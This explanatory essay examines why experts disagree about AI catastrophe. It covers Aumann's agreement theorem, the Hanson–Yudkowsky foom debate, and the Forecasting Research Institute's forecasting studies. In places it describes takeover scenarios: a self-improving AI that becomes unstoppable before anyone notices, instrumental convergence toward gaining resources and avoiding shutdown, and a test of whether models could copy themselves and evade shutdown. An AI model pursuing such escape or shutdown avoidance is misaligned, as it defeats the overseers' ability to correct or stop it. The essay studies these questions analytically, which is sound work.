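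A commenter on Dai's post gave a better reply. If the calculation is too hard, the commenter argued, each person should admit being unsure what to believe, and neither has good grounds for thinking their own answer is better than the other's. Dai granted that this made a lot of intuitive sense. Under this argument, two AI experts would not have to agree, but they would have to be less confident. Dai still thought that people trying to be rational would often have to give up before reaching agreement, because they may have different priors, use different computational shortcuts, make errors, or fail to exchange all their information. Dai knew of no general method for solving any of these problems.

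### Do people have a common prior?

Two experts with different priors can interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree. Unless step 2 is right, neither has done anything wrong.

The game theorist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. In 1976, Aumann remarked that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He did not think this evidence conclusive, since someone can respect a colleague's acumen and still suspect the colleague of a systematic bias. Aumann was therefore using known disagreements as evidence about which of his assumptions fail in practice, and he did not conclude that the people involved ought to converge.

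The best way to defend step 2 is to ask where priors come from. Suppose Mary was born with a gloomy temperament and a high prior for disaster, and John with a sunny temperament and a low one. Cowen and Hanson summarise an argument by Hanson that Mary should be able to consider how likely it was that she would get John's prior and he would get hers. On this argument, their priors should be the same if she thinks this swap was as likely as what actually happened, or if both think the chance of getting each prior had nothing to do with whether disaster will occur. It would be odd for Mary to admit that luck unrelated to AI made her a pessimist, but still treat her pessimism as a guide to AI.

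Mary could deny that her high starting point was luck. Perhaps years in computer security taught her how often complicated systems fail. In that case, her starting point reflects evidence that she and John can discuss.

Hanson's argument makes different priors harder to defend, but it is an argument for a norm and not part of the theorem. Some theorists hold that no differences in priors are rational, others hold that any prior is as good as any other, and many take positions in between. Two experts who accepted the norm would still have to work out which prior they should have shared.

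### Agreement among people who trust each other

*Aumann-agreement is common* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that people agree in Aumann's way all the time and hardly notice, whereas the critics so far have mostly treated agreement as rare. On a trip to Norway, the author believed a ferry company's website about departure times and a museum about a sailor who fell off a raft. Each case began as a disagreement in the theorem's sense, because the author and the source assigned different probabilities to the same event, and it ended as soon as the author learned what the source claimed. People settle such disagreements quickly, so the ones they call "disagreements" are those left over, mainly between people who don't trust each other.

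AI researchers presumably do the same when they accept each other's reports of an experiment, so their persistent disputes about catastrophe are a poor sample of how well they respond to one another. But in most of the Norwegian examples only one party had the facts, and nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Trust can also mislead, as when a train company's website kept offering seats after a storm had damaged the line, and the author believed it until someone else mentioned the flooding.

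The post also stresses that people who agree in this way are pooling evidence, so they need not end up with a compromise, as Abigail and Benjamin's coin showed. If two people share a prior and then see independent evidence, their pooled odds are the prior odds multiplied by both likelihood ratios. Suppose two experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% and 10%. If both started from 1%, each has seen evidence that raised the estimate, and their pooled estimate should be about 37%. If both started from 30%, each has seen evidence that lowered it, and their pooled estimate should be about 1.3%. Both results fall outside the range from 5% to 10%, so even ideal reasoners can break the rule in step 5.

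Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, agrees that people resolve many disagreements without noticing, but objects to trust as a remedy for the rest. He compares believing an honest person to believing a barometer, which makes sense only insofar as its reading depends on the weather. In his example, Jade mistakes a fifth of all grey objects for green, and Ruby mistakes a fifth of them for red. They argue when they are shown a series of grey objects. If each learns to see things the other's way, they will agree that 20% are green and 20% are red, and both will be more wrong than before. To get the right answer, they have to reject each other's mistakes and consult a colour chart. Experts could go wrong in the same way if one gives way on how soon powerful AI will arrive in exchange for the other giving way on how dangerous it will be.

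Davis also infers that, because most real disagreements are persistent and predictable, at least one side is behaving as if it had some goal other than the truth, though it may be biased without lying. This goes too far because, as commenters pointed out to him, sharing all their evidence and reasoning may take people too much time or effort, and two honest people can fail to converge if one wrongly suspects the other of dishonesty.

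### Who should move?

Step 1 also implies that if two experts have different credences, at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. A commenter on Dai's post wrote that you can then change your mind either about the topic or about whether you are both rational enough for the proof to apply. The proof gives no reason to prefer the first option.

What the experts should do depends on which condition has failed. If they have not finished exchanging evidence, they should keep exchanging it, and neither can say beforehand whose estimate will move. If their priors differ, both may have handled the evidence perfectly, and only a further norm about priors could require either to change. If one of them has made a mistake, that person should correct it, even if this means moving all the way to the other's estimate. The conclusion that both should move requires a premise about what to do when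 neither can tell who made the mistake.

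## Why did Hanson and Yudkowsky fail to agree about an intelligence explosion?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about *foom* on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Foom is a scenario in which a single AI system improves itself very quickly until its abilities far exceed those of humans. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a live debate from 2011 and some later essays. Neither man changed his mind on the main question.

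### Where they started

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew the literature on disagreement well. Cowen and Hanson thanked Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements of their paper on dishonest disagreement. Even after attacking the modesty argument, Yudkowsky wrote in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (December 2008) that he and Hanson both believed two rationalists should not have common knowledge of a factual disagreement "unless something is very wrong".

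They also agreed about much of the future. Hanson wrote that November that they both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly on which kind would come first. Hanson expected *emulations*, software copies of human brains, and Yudkowsky expected programs written by hand.

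Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%. Yudkowsky's reply corrected him about who first had the idea but did not address the number. If Hanson read him correctly, their odds differed by a factor of at least 11.

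Hanson was less sure of his method than readers might infer from his 1% estimate. He relied on a long-run pattern in economic growth, and when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern did not continue, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

### Yudkowsky's case for foom

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He thought the AI would end up far smarter than anything else and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

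Yudkowsky thought of intelligence as a kind of search. Very few arrangements of a car's parts make a working car, and a mind is powerful if it can find such rare arrangements. Natural selection also searches, though blindly and slowly. For most of history, the searching process itself hardly changed. The cats that selection produced did not improve selection, and people invented science without redesigning the human brain. He thought an AI that could rewrite its own program would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. A weak AI would fail at this, much as a chimpanzee would if told to redesign its brain, but above some threshold the improvements would keep leading to further improvements.

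In one of his slogans, Yudkowsky asks what happens once computers are doing the research, if computing power doubles every 18 months. Suppose each doubling takes 18 months of work by researchers thinking at normal speed. If the researchers are programs on the newest computers, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. But each doubling might also be harder than the last. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed and difficulty cancel out, and every doubling still takes 18 months.

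| Doubling | Months, if each takes the same work | Months, if each takes twice the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 4.5 | 18 |
| Fourth | 2.25 | 18 |
| First twenty together | just under 36 | 360 |

In *True Sources of Disagreement* Yudkowsky wrote the first case as an equation, for a civilisation of emulated people. Let *s* be the research time that they have experienced and *t* the time on the calendar. If computers get faster in proportion to eˢ, and the researchers run on those computers, then

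ds/dt = eˢ, so s = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. The researchers' speed is 1/(C − t), which grows without limit as *t* approaches C. Yudkowsky did not insist on infinity. He expected growth of this shape for as long as computing power would otherwise have kept growing exponentially.

The outcome then depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Yudkowsky's main evidence was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and very similar in design, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. He inferred that the returns to better brains had not diminished up to the human level. He saw no reason for them to start diminishing there, because the human brain has many visible flaws. Its neurons also run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and a mind running a million times faster than a human's would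 experience a year every 31 seconds.

Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, or "foom", to take either less than a week or more than a century. An ordinary computer processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he thought it would be a coincidence if the number of steps in a foom fell within that fairly narrow range. But he was not committed to a particular timescale, and said that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument just as well.

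All this could happen with many AIs improving together. Yudkowsky argued that one would get far ahead because the AI projects of the time wrote most of their own code and could hardly use what one another's programs had learned. He compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members. In 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more big insights into intelligence. The team that found the last one might have the only AI that worked.

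### Hanson's case against it

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

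Hanson found a similar pattern in economic history. In the last few million years, he argued, growth has sped up greatly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Another such jump might come within a century and leave the world economy doubling every week to month, instead of about every 16 years. In the scenario Hanson favours, as Haggstrom (2013) describes it, people copy their minds cheaply onto computers, and this quickly transforms the labour market and the economy.

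However, the first movers did less well with each transition. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Industry made parts of northern Europe powerful, but Edinburgh, one of its early centres, did not come to dominate the world. Hanson thought the gains had spread more evenly because information leaked more easily. Companies try to keep secrets but mostly fail, and a team with thirty insights that nobody else has will usually face rivals with thirty of their own.

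Hanson also distinguished a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many particular things it knows and can do. He compared minds to New York, which is a great city because of thousands of details, and which few residents would leave for a better-planned city in the desert. If minds are like this, an AI with a brilliant design and little content would remain far behind everyone else. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its power would make it about a million times as powerful, a gain of six orders of magnitude. Hanson thought it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this was too many. He expected two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and advanced nanotechnology, and more after that.

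Hanson accepted that a mathematical model with only two factors that speed each other up can produce growth to infinity. But in real economies, dozens of factors affect one another and some of them slow things down, so the result is usually ordinary exponential growth, as in the right-hand column of the table.

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's comparison with earlier jumps. He wrote that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI by one name very nearly assumes the conclusion. He also argued that past trends in computing are a poor guide to what engineers who think much faster would do, because those trends depended on engineers who all thought at human speed. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related objection. Looking at similar past projects corrects people's known tendency to underestimate how long their own will take, but that doesn't show that extrapolating past trends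 is reliable in general.

Neither case was decisive in 2008, since both men were extrapolating from a handful of events.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

Yudkowsky expected the real cause of the disagreement to be hard to find. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* he argued that if both sides could easily state their true reasons, they would settle a dispute at their first meeting. The remaining causes include intuitions that are hard to put into words, professional habits of thought, emotional commitments and self-deception. People often told him that they rejected his ideas because he had no PhD. He doubted that this was their real reason, because Eric Drexler had spent six years working out the technical details of nanotechnology and earning a PhD, and as far as Yudkowsky knew this had not persuaded the people who had asked for one. Hanson replied that there need not be a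 single true objection, because many things can contribute to an estimate, including a person's credentials and what qualified reviewers say.

Two days later, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky traced the dispute to Hanson's models, which he said treated minds as sealed boxes that behaved like people but cost less. Yudkowsky wanted to ask what would happen if someone made the brain inside the box bigger, faster or better designed. Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky's concepts were "unvetted", meaning that no community of researchers had tested them on real problems. Yudkowsky suspected that this was not Hanson's true objection, because he thought Hanson's own model of growth with machine intelligence was no better tested. Hanson answered that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of growth, and that they were in the best position to judge.

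Yudkowsky then suggested the economist James Miller as a referee, and Hanson suggested his colleague Garett Jones. Yudkowsky was interested in Jones but asked whether he had already discussed the issue with Hanson. Yudkowsky likewise would not cite an acquaintance of his own, because he had influenced that person's opinions. Finney's "honest broker" is hard to find in a small field, where the people who know enough to judge have often heard one side first.

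In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson tried to describe both outlooks. In his own, impersonal competition slowly shapes people's abilities, beliefs and values. In the outlook he attributed to Yudkowsky, a team of geniuses makes a god, which remakes the universe according to what the team told it to love. Yudkowsky replied that this description did not represent his views "even poorly".

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to a shared crux when they discussed architectural insights. Hanson had suggested that the dispute came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly someone could find many such insights. Yudkowsky asked himself almost the same question. In *What Core Argument?* Hanson quoted what he took to be the answer, a passage about the brain's flaws and slow neurons, and objected that it didn't address how much architecture contributes. Yudkowsky replied that the passage had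 not been an answer to that question. He had already written that he, like Hanson, felt "burned" by the conversation and doubted they would finish it.

### Exchanging reasons and averaging opinions

*The Mechanics of Disagreement*, from 10 December, explains why Yudkowsky would not just average his estimate with Hanson's. Suppose you tell an ideal reasoner that there is an 80% probability that a fair coin landed heads, and the reasoner replies that the probability is now 25%. Your 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and the reasoner's 25% to odds of 1/3. If the reasoner has already taken your evidence into account, the reasoner's own evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 1/12. Assuming that the two sets of evidence are independent, you should accept 25%. Averaging the two probabilities to get 52.5% would discard information.

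Like Aaronson, Yudkowsky did not see this as bargaining. He thought people should change their minds for their own benefit.

The difficulty starts when the two do not fully trust each other. Suppose your arguments seem to have a strength of 40, and you cut this to 4 to allow for your own errors. The other person thinks you should have cut it to 2. When they say 25%, or odds of 1/3, their own evidence must have a strength of 1/6. If you are confident in your 4, you will multiply it by 1/6 and conclude that heads has a 40% probability. (The post gives 57%, an arithmetic error.) You and the other person now disagree about how reliable you are, and neither of you can settle that by looking at the coin.

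In theory, Hanson and Yudkowsky could go on to discuss each other's reliability, but Yudkowsky thought that in practice such arguments end in "psychoanalysis and noise". He listed three reasons people might give for continuing to disagree: my opponent's arguments are clearly flawed, my opponent clearly hasn't taken my arguments into account, or my opponent is clearly overconfident. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson added that if you knew your opponent would persist only when one of these conditions clearly held, their persistence would be a reason for you to back down.

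Hanson saw more value in moving toward the other person's view. He later told Dai that people can resolve a disagreement this way, and that refusing to is irrational if it makes them less accurate on average. Dai asked how far they should move and what the average was taken over. Finney proposed a test closer to the theorem, in which the two sides would take turns stating their probabilities without giving any arguments. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate mostly consisted of arguments and included few probabilities.

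### What happened after 2008

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky told the audience about Aumann's theorem and said it was "really quite embarrassing" that he and Hanson had not yet agreed.

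Before the debate, 45 people supported Yudkowsky's side and 40 supported Hanson's. Afterward, the figures were 32 and 33. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson claimed a win but gave it little weight because contrarians usually win such votes. Perhaps more interesting is that 20 fewer people took a side. The arguments made the audience less certain, but neither speaker changed his position.

They did exchange some evidence. Yudkowsky brought up an argument that whoever had emulations 10% faster than everyone else's would soon control the whole market. He conceded that this would probably fail in real life, citing a study he had read about on Hanson's blog, in which some factories were five times as productive as others and the worst took ten years to go out of business. He could change his mind on a narrow question when there was data, but this did not shift his view of foom.

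On the larger question, Hanson and Yudkowsky still interpreted the same facts differently. Hanson accepted that humans had far outdone chimpanzees, but he attributed this to culture, since language lets people accumulate one another's discoveries. He did not think it required big improvements in the brain's architecture.

In 2012 Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each player picks the set of past cases that suits his conclusion. He thought Hanson treated farming and industry as the one true analogy. Hanson denied this in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), saying he claimed only that the earlier jumps in growth offered a "useful, if weak" starting point. He granted that the ability of AIs to redesign themselves would be a new factor, but argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over millions of years and growth had sped up so much only three times.

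Hanson's estimate has hardly changed. He told Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that the probability was again less than 1%, this time for a fast AI takeoff that ends the world. In 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who argues that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* describes how Shapira meant this to be the authoritative follow-up to the 2008 debate. Hanson put the probability of doom under 1% and Shapira put it at about 50%, roughly a hundredfold difference in odds. Shapira had studied Hanson's position closely beforehand and found it unusually hard to pin down because so many separate claims and studies supported it.

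Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning in the 2010s had advanced and generalised much faster, and earlier, than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. AI had become highly capable before any intelligence explosion. But he took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his arguments, and it did not lead him to expect a gentler future.

Hanson's predictions had trouble too. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, but today's language models owe a great deal to fairly simple designs and enormous amounts of data. Much of that data is human writing, however, and Hanson had said that AI would need to inherit big chunks of human knowledge, so both men can find support for their views in language models.

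In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI whose title is its thesis. In January 2026 he was still debating the subject, this time with the futurists Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). He knew them from a mailing list where, years earlier, he had been enthusiastic about superintelligence. So he has radically changed his mind about AI at least once.

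### Evidence that might come too late

An intelligence explosion of the kind Yudkowsky predicts would prove him right, but it might leave nobody able to concede the argument. In Hanson's summary of the scenario, the AI goes from weak and unnoticed to unstoppable within weeks, and others never get a chance to see the danger and destroy it. No single event would prove Hanson right, since each year without such an explosion is only weak evidence against one.

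Suppose two people agree that an intelligence explosion, if it happens at all, is equally likely to happen in any of the next 50 years. One thinks there is a 10% chance that it will happen, and the other thinks there is a 1% chance. If 25 years pass without one, both should halve their odds. Their credences fall to about 5% and 0.5%, but their odds still differ by a factor of 11.

Hanson usually prefers to wait for evidence. In 2008 he asked Yudkowsky whether there was some way to put off thinking about the problem until it appeared. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he said that most problems are best left until they appear in a substantial form, though there could be exceptions. This rule is sensible when a problem grows slowly enough for people to respond. Yudkowsky claims that an intelligence explosion would be an exception, and waiting for evidence would not reveal that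 in time.

A slower intelligence explosion would leave more time for persuasion. When Yudkowsky allowed that it might take two years, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that people have kept secrets for two years before. Earlier signs may also appear, such as the acceleration of AI research that evaluators measured in 2026. But such signs would settle only part of the dispute, because Hanson also expected machines to speed up growth. A better test of their disagreement is whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest.

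Evidence for foom would arrive late, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could both reason well for decades without seeing the observation that would bring them to agree. This delay does not make foom more likely.

### Did the theorem apply?

Hanson and Yudkowsky stated their disagreement to each other publicly, in writing and on stage. But their exact credences were never common knowledge, because Hanson gave only an upper limit for his own and a guess at Yudkowsky's. The event they were discussing also varied, from a takeover within a week to one that took two years.

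This does little to excuse their disagreement. In *On Disagreement, Again*, Hanson points to a stronger result, that rational people with a common prior cannot even have a common belief about whose estimate is higher, yet both men knew that Yudkowsky's was higher.

More importantly, neither could treat the other's estimate as a complete summary of the evidence. Early in the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson seemed to think he knew what Yudkowsky would say next, and was wrong. Yudkowsky was therefore reluctant to adopt Hanson's view on the assumption that Hanson had already taken his own fully into account. His reaction to *Two Visions Of Heritage* suggests that he was not much less reluctant three weeks later. In the coin example, accepting the other person's 25% makes sense only if they have understood and fairly weighed what you told them.

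It is also doubtful that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a prior. They knew much of the same history, from the origin of life to the industrial revolution, but disagreed about which parts of it resembled AI. If their priors differed, Hanson's argument about the origins of priors would still require each of them to explain why his own was the better guide, and they did argue about this. Hanson defended concepts that economists had tested for decades, and Yudkowsky replied that those economists had only studied humans.

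Hanson and Yudkowsky were also not ideal Bayesians, as both would have admitted, and they stopped debating before they had finished. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't apply to their debate, because they met so few of its conditions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted the norm that they should not leave a disagreement like this unresolved, and they made a serious attempt to find its source. They gave up after identifying the crux, while their numbers were still vague. Because they did not fully carry out the norm, their disagreement does not show that it would have failed if they had kept going.

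Hanson and Yudkowsky may also have broken the stricter norm that each should move toward the other, depending on whose opinions count. Yudkowsky had never accepted that norm. Hanson could say that he was already deferring to a larger group, since most AI researchers and growth economists thought foom far less likely than Yudkowsky did.

Hanson's position on disagreement has since softened. In *On Disagreement, Again*, which he wrote after rereading a book by Yudkowsky, he allows people to reject an apparent consensus if they can identify something about the topic that badly impairs most people's thinking. He also gives more freedom to disagree to someone who knows a subject nearly as well as anyone alive, but lacks the credentials to prove it, in a field where being right brings no quick reward. Yudkowsky arguably fit that description in 2008.

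## What happened when opposing groups spent weeks comparing arguments?

Hanson and Yudkowsky never put precise numbers on their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought larger groups together to argue about AI risk and recorded their probabilities before and after.

The first attempt was the 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had "materially moved the other's views".

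Readers of the results suggested several reasons why participants didn't agree more. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Another commentator recalled that team members wrote to each other less and less as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have produced more agreement.

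### The 2023 collaboration

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

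The sceptical group had eleven members, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had taken part in the tournament, where they gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and explained their reasons well. The concerned group's eleven members were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected each to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended or approved these members. The foundation also funds work to reduce the risks of AI, so it had a view of its own. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed and were willing to discuss it, so the study can't show how common either view is.

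The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is much stricter than one that counts the death of a tenth of humanity.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists. Everyone explained their forecasts on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's credence. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

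### How far they moved

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the medians started about 330 times apart and ended about 210 times apart. Each median moved about as much as it would after one weak piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 6/5 for the sceptics and 3/4 for the concerned group. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

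Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change, and one corrected a typing error.

Much of this had little to do with the other group's arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who moved gave regulation or growing public awareness as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. The fall in the group's median from 25% was entirely due to another of the three, who happened to be in the middle of the group and went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

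The arguments had some effect. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after forum discussions and short forecasting exercises suggested that AI might take over without immediately killing everyone. A sceptic raised theirs, partly because of a discussion of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The sceptic later lowered it again because they expected regulation to slow AI progress.

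Two other sceptics raised their estimates for reasons similar to those behind Aumann's theorem. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, but still ended with a lower forecast than they had started with. The other thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and concluded that it was already too low. This sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later did so again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

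Small changes of mind are common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies with their opponents and could argue over new data, while the participants in the AI project worked mostly from each other's arguments and the news.

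### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain why the concerned group worried about rapid progress, instrumental convergence, incentives to be careless, and the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

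The two groups' lists of the best arguments for concern didn't match exactly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive, which the sceptics' list left out. The sceptics were also much more likely to include the need for caution. That is a good reason to prepare for a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more probable, so it gave the sceptics no reason to raise their forecasts.

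Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as explanations for the disagreement as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right. The participants put in the time and could repeat each other's arguments. But the researchers acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

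The two groups also had unequal help in understanding each other's case. The sceptics had a reading list and meetings with specialists on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent introduction to the sceptical case and heard it mostly from superforecasters, some of whom admitted that technical questions, such as the future price of computing, were outside their expertise. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, and even they may not have specialised in AI, because the tournament also recruited experts on other subjects. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if concerned AI researchers spent eight weeks with sceptical ones.

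### How the institute scored a crux

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast more carefully, in about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by 2030.

For each question, participants gave their probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of existential catastrophe if it was. Their probability of catastrophe if the answer was no can be calculated from these, because the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal their current probability of catastrophe. A question that would greatly change someone's mind may still be a poor crux if the answer that would change it is very unlikely.

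One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The institute illustrates the scoring with a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
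|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe, current credence | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Existential catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Existential catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The institute needs a single probability of "yes" for the pair, so it takes the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

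0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The answer should therefore narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about one point, or a little under 5%. The institute's own measure, which uses logarithmic scores, gives 5.35%.

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would converge only if METR found nothing, mainly because Yael would become less worried.

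Yael has no reason to expect convergence. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if it is calculated with her own probability of 31.5% instead of the pair's 22.2%, and falls to 20.9 points with Blake's 15%. Neither can expect their own credence to change on average, but Blake thinks "no" is more likely than Yael does, so Blake expects her credence to fall.

### Why one question was unlikely to settle it

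Someone with a very low estimate of a risk can only rarely expect to raise it sharply. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise their estimate to 1%. If they did, their average future estimate would be above 0.1%. The median sceptic said that a "yes" on the METR question would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

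A single question can still settle a large disagreement if the disagreement is almost entirely about that question. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives extinction from AI a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives this transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will then agree almost completely about the risk of extinction.

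The real groups disagreed about too many things for this to work. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could greatly reduce a disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already. Alice and Bob are an exception, but the claim is plausible for people who have been arguing for weeks, because they would tend to find such a question and share what they know about it.

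Rapid economic growth was a poor crux for the participants. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. By the institute's measure, learning whether such growth would occur would be more likely to drive the two groups apart.

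Several other popular topics, including American economic growth of 4% a year until 2030 and compulsory testing of AI systems, made no difference to the median participant in either group. The two groups' most important questions were mostly different, although both groups cared a lot about whether their own peers changed their minds.

The 5% applies to one question at a time. The institute didn't ask how people would respond to several answers together, and a series of surprising answers might have a much larger effect.

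The figure is also rough, since people are not very good at predicting how they will change their minds. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second at least ten times as bad. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the probability of existential catastrophe at 37% if both happened. When concerned participants spent an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. They also tended to say that new policies would not affect their estimates much, yet three lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to AI.

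All these forecasts date from spring 2023, and AI has since advanced faster than either group in the earlier tournament expected. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts were closer on this question, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The short-run record so far gives neither group much reason to defer to the other.

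### A thousand years instead of eighty

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country (in 2020–2022 this was Bolivia, at about 5.7). The two groups' median forecasts of the chance that at least one of these outcomes would happen were much closer.

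| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

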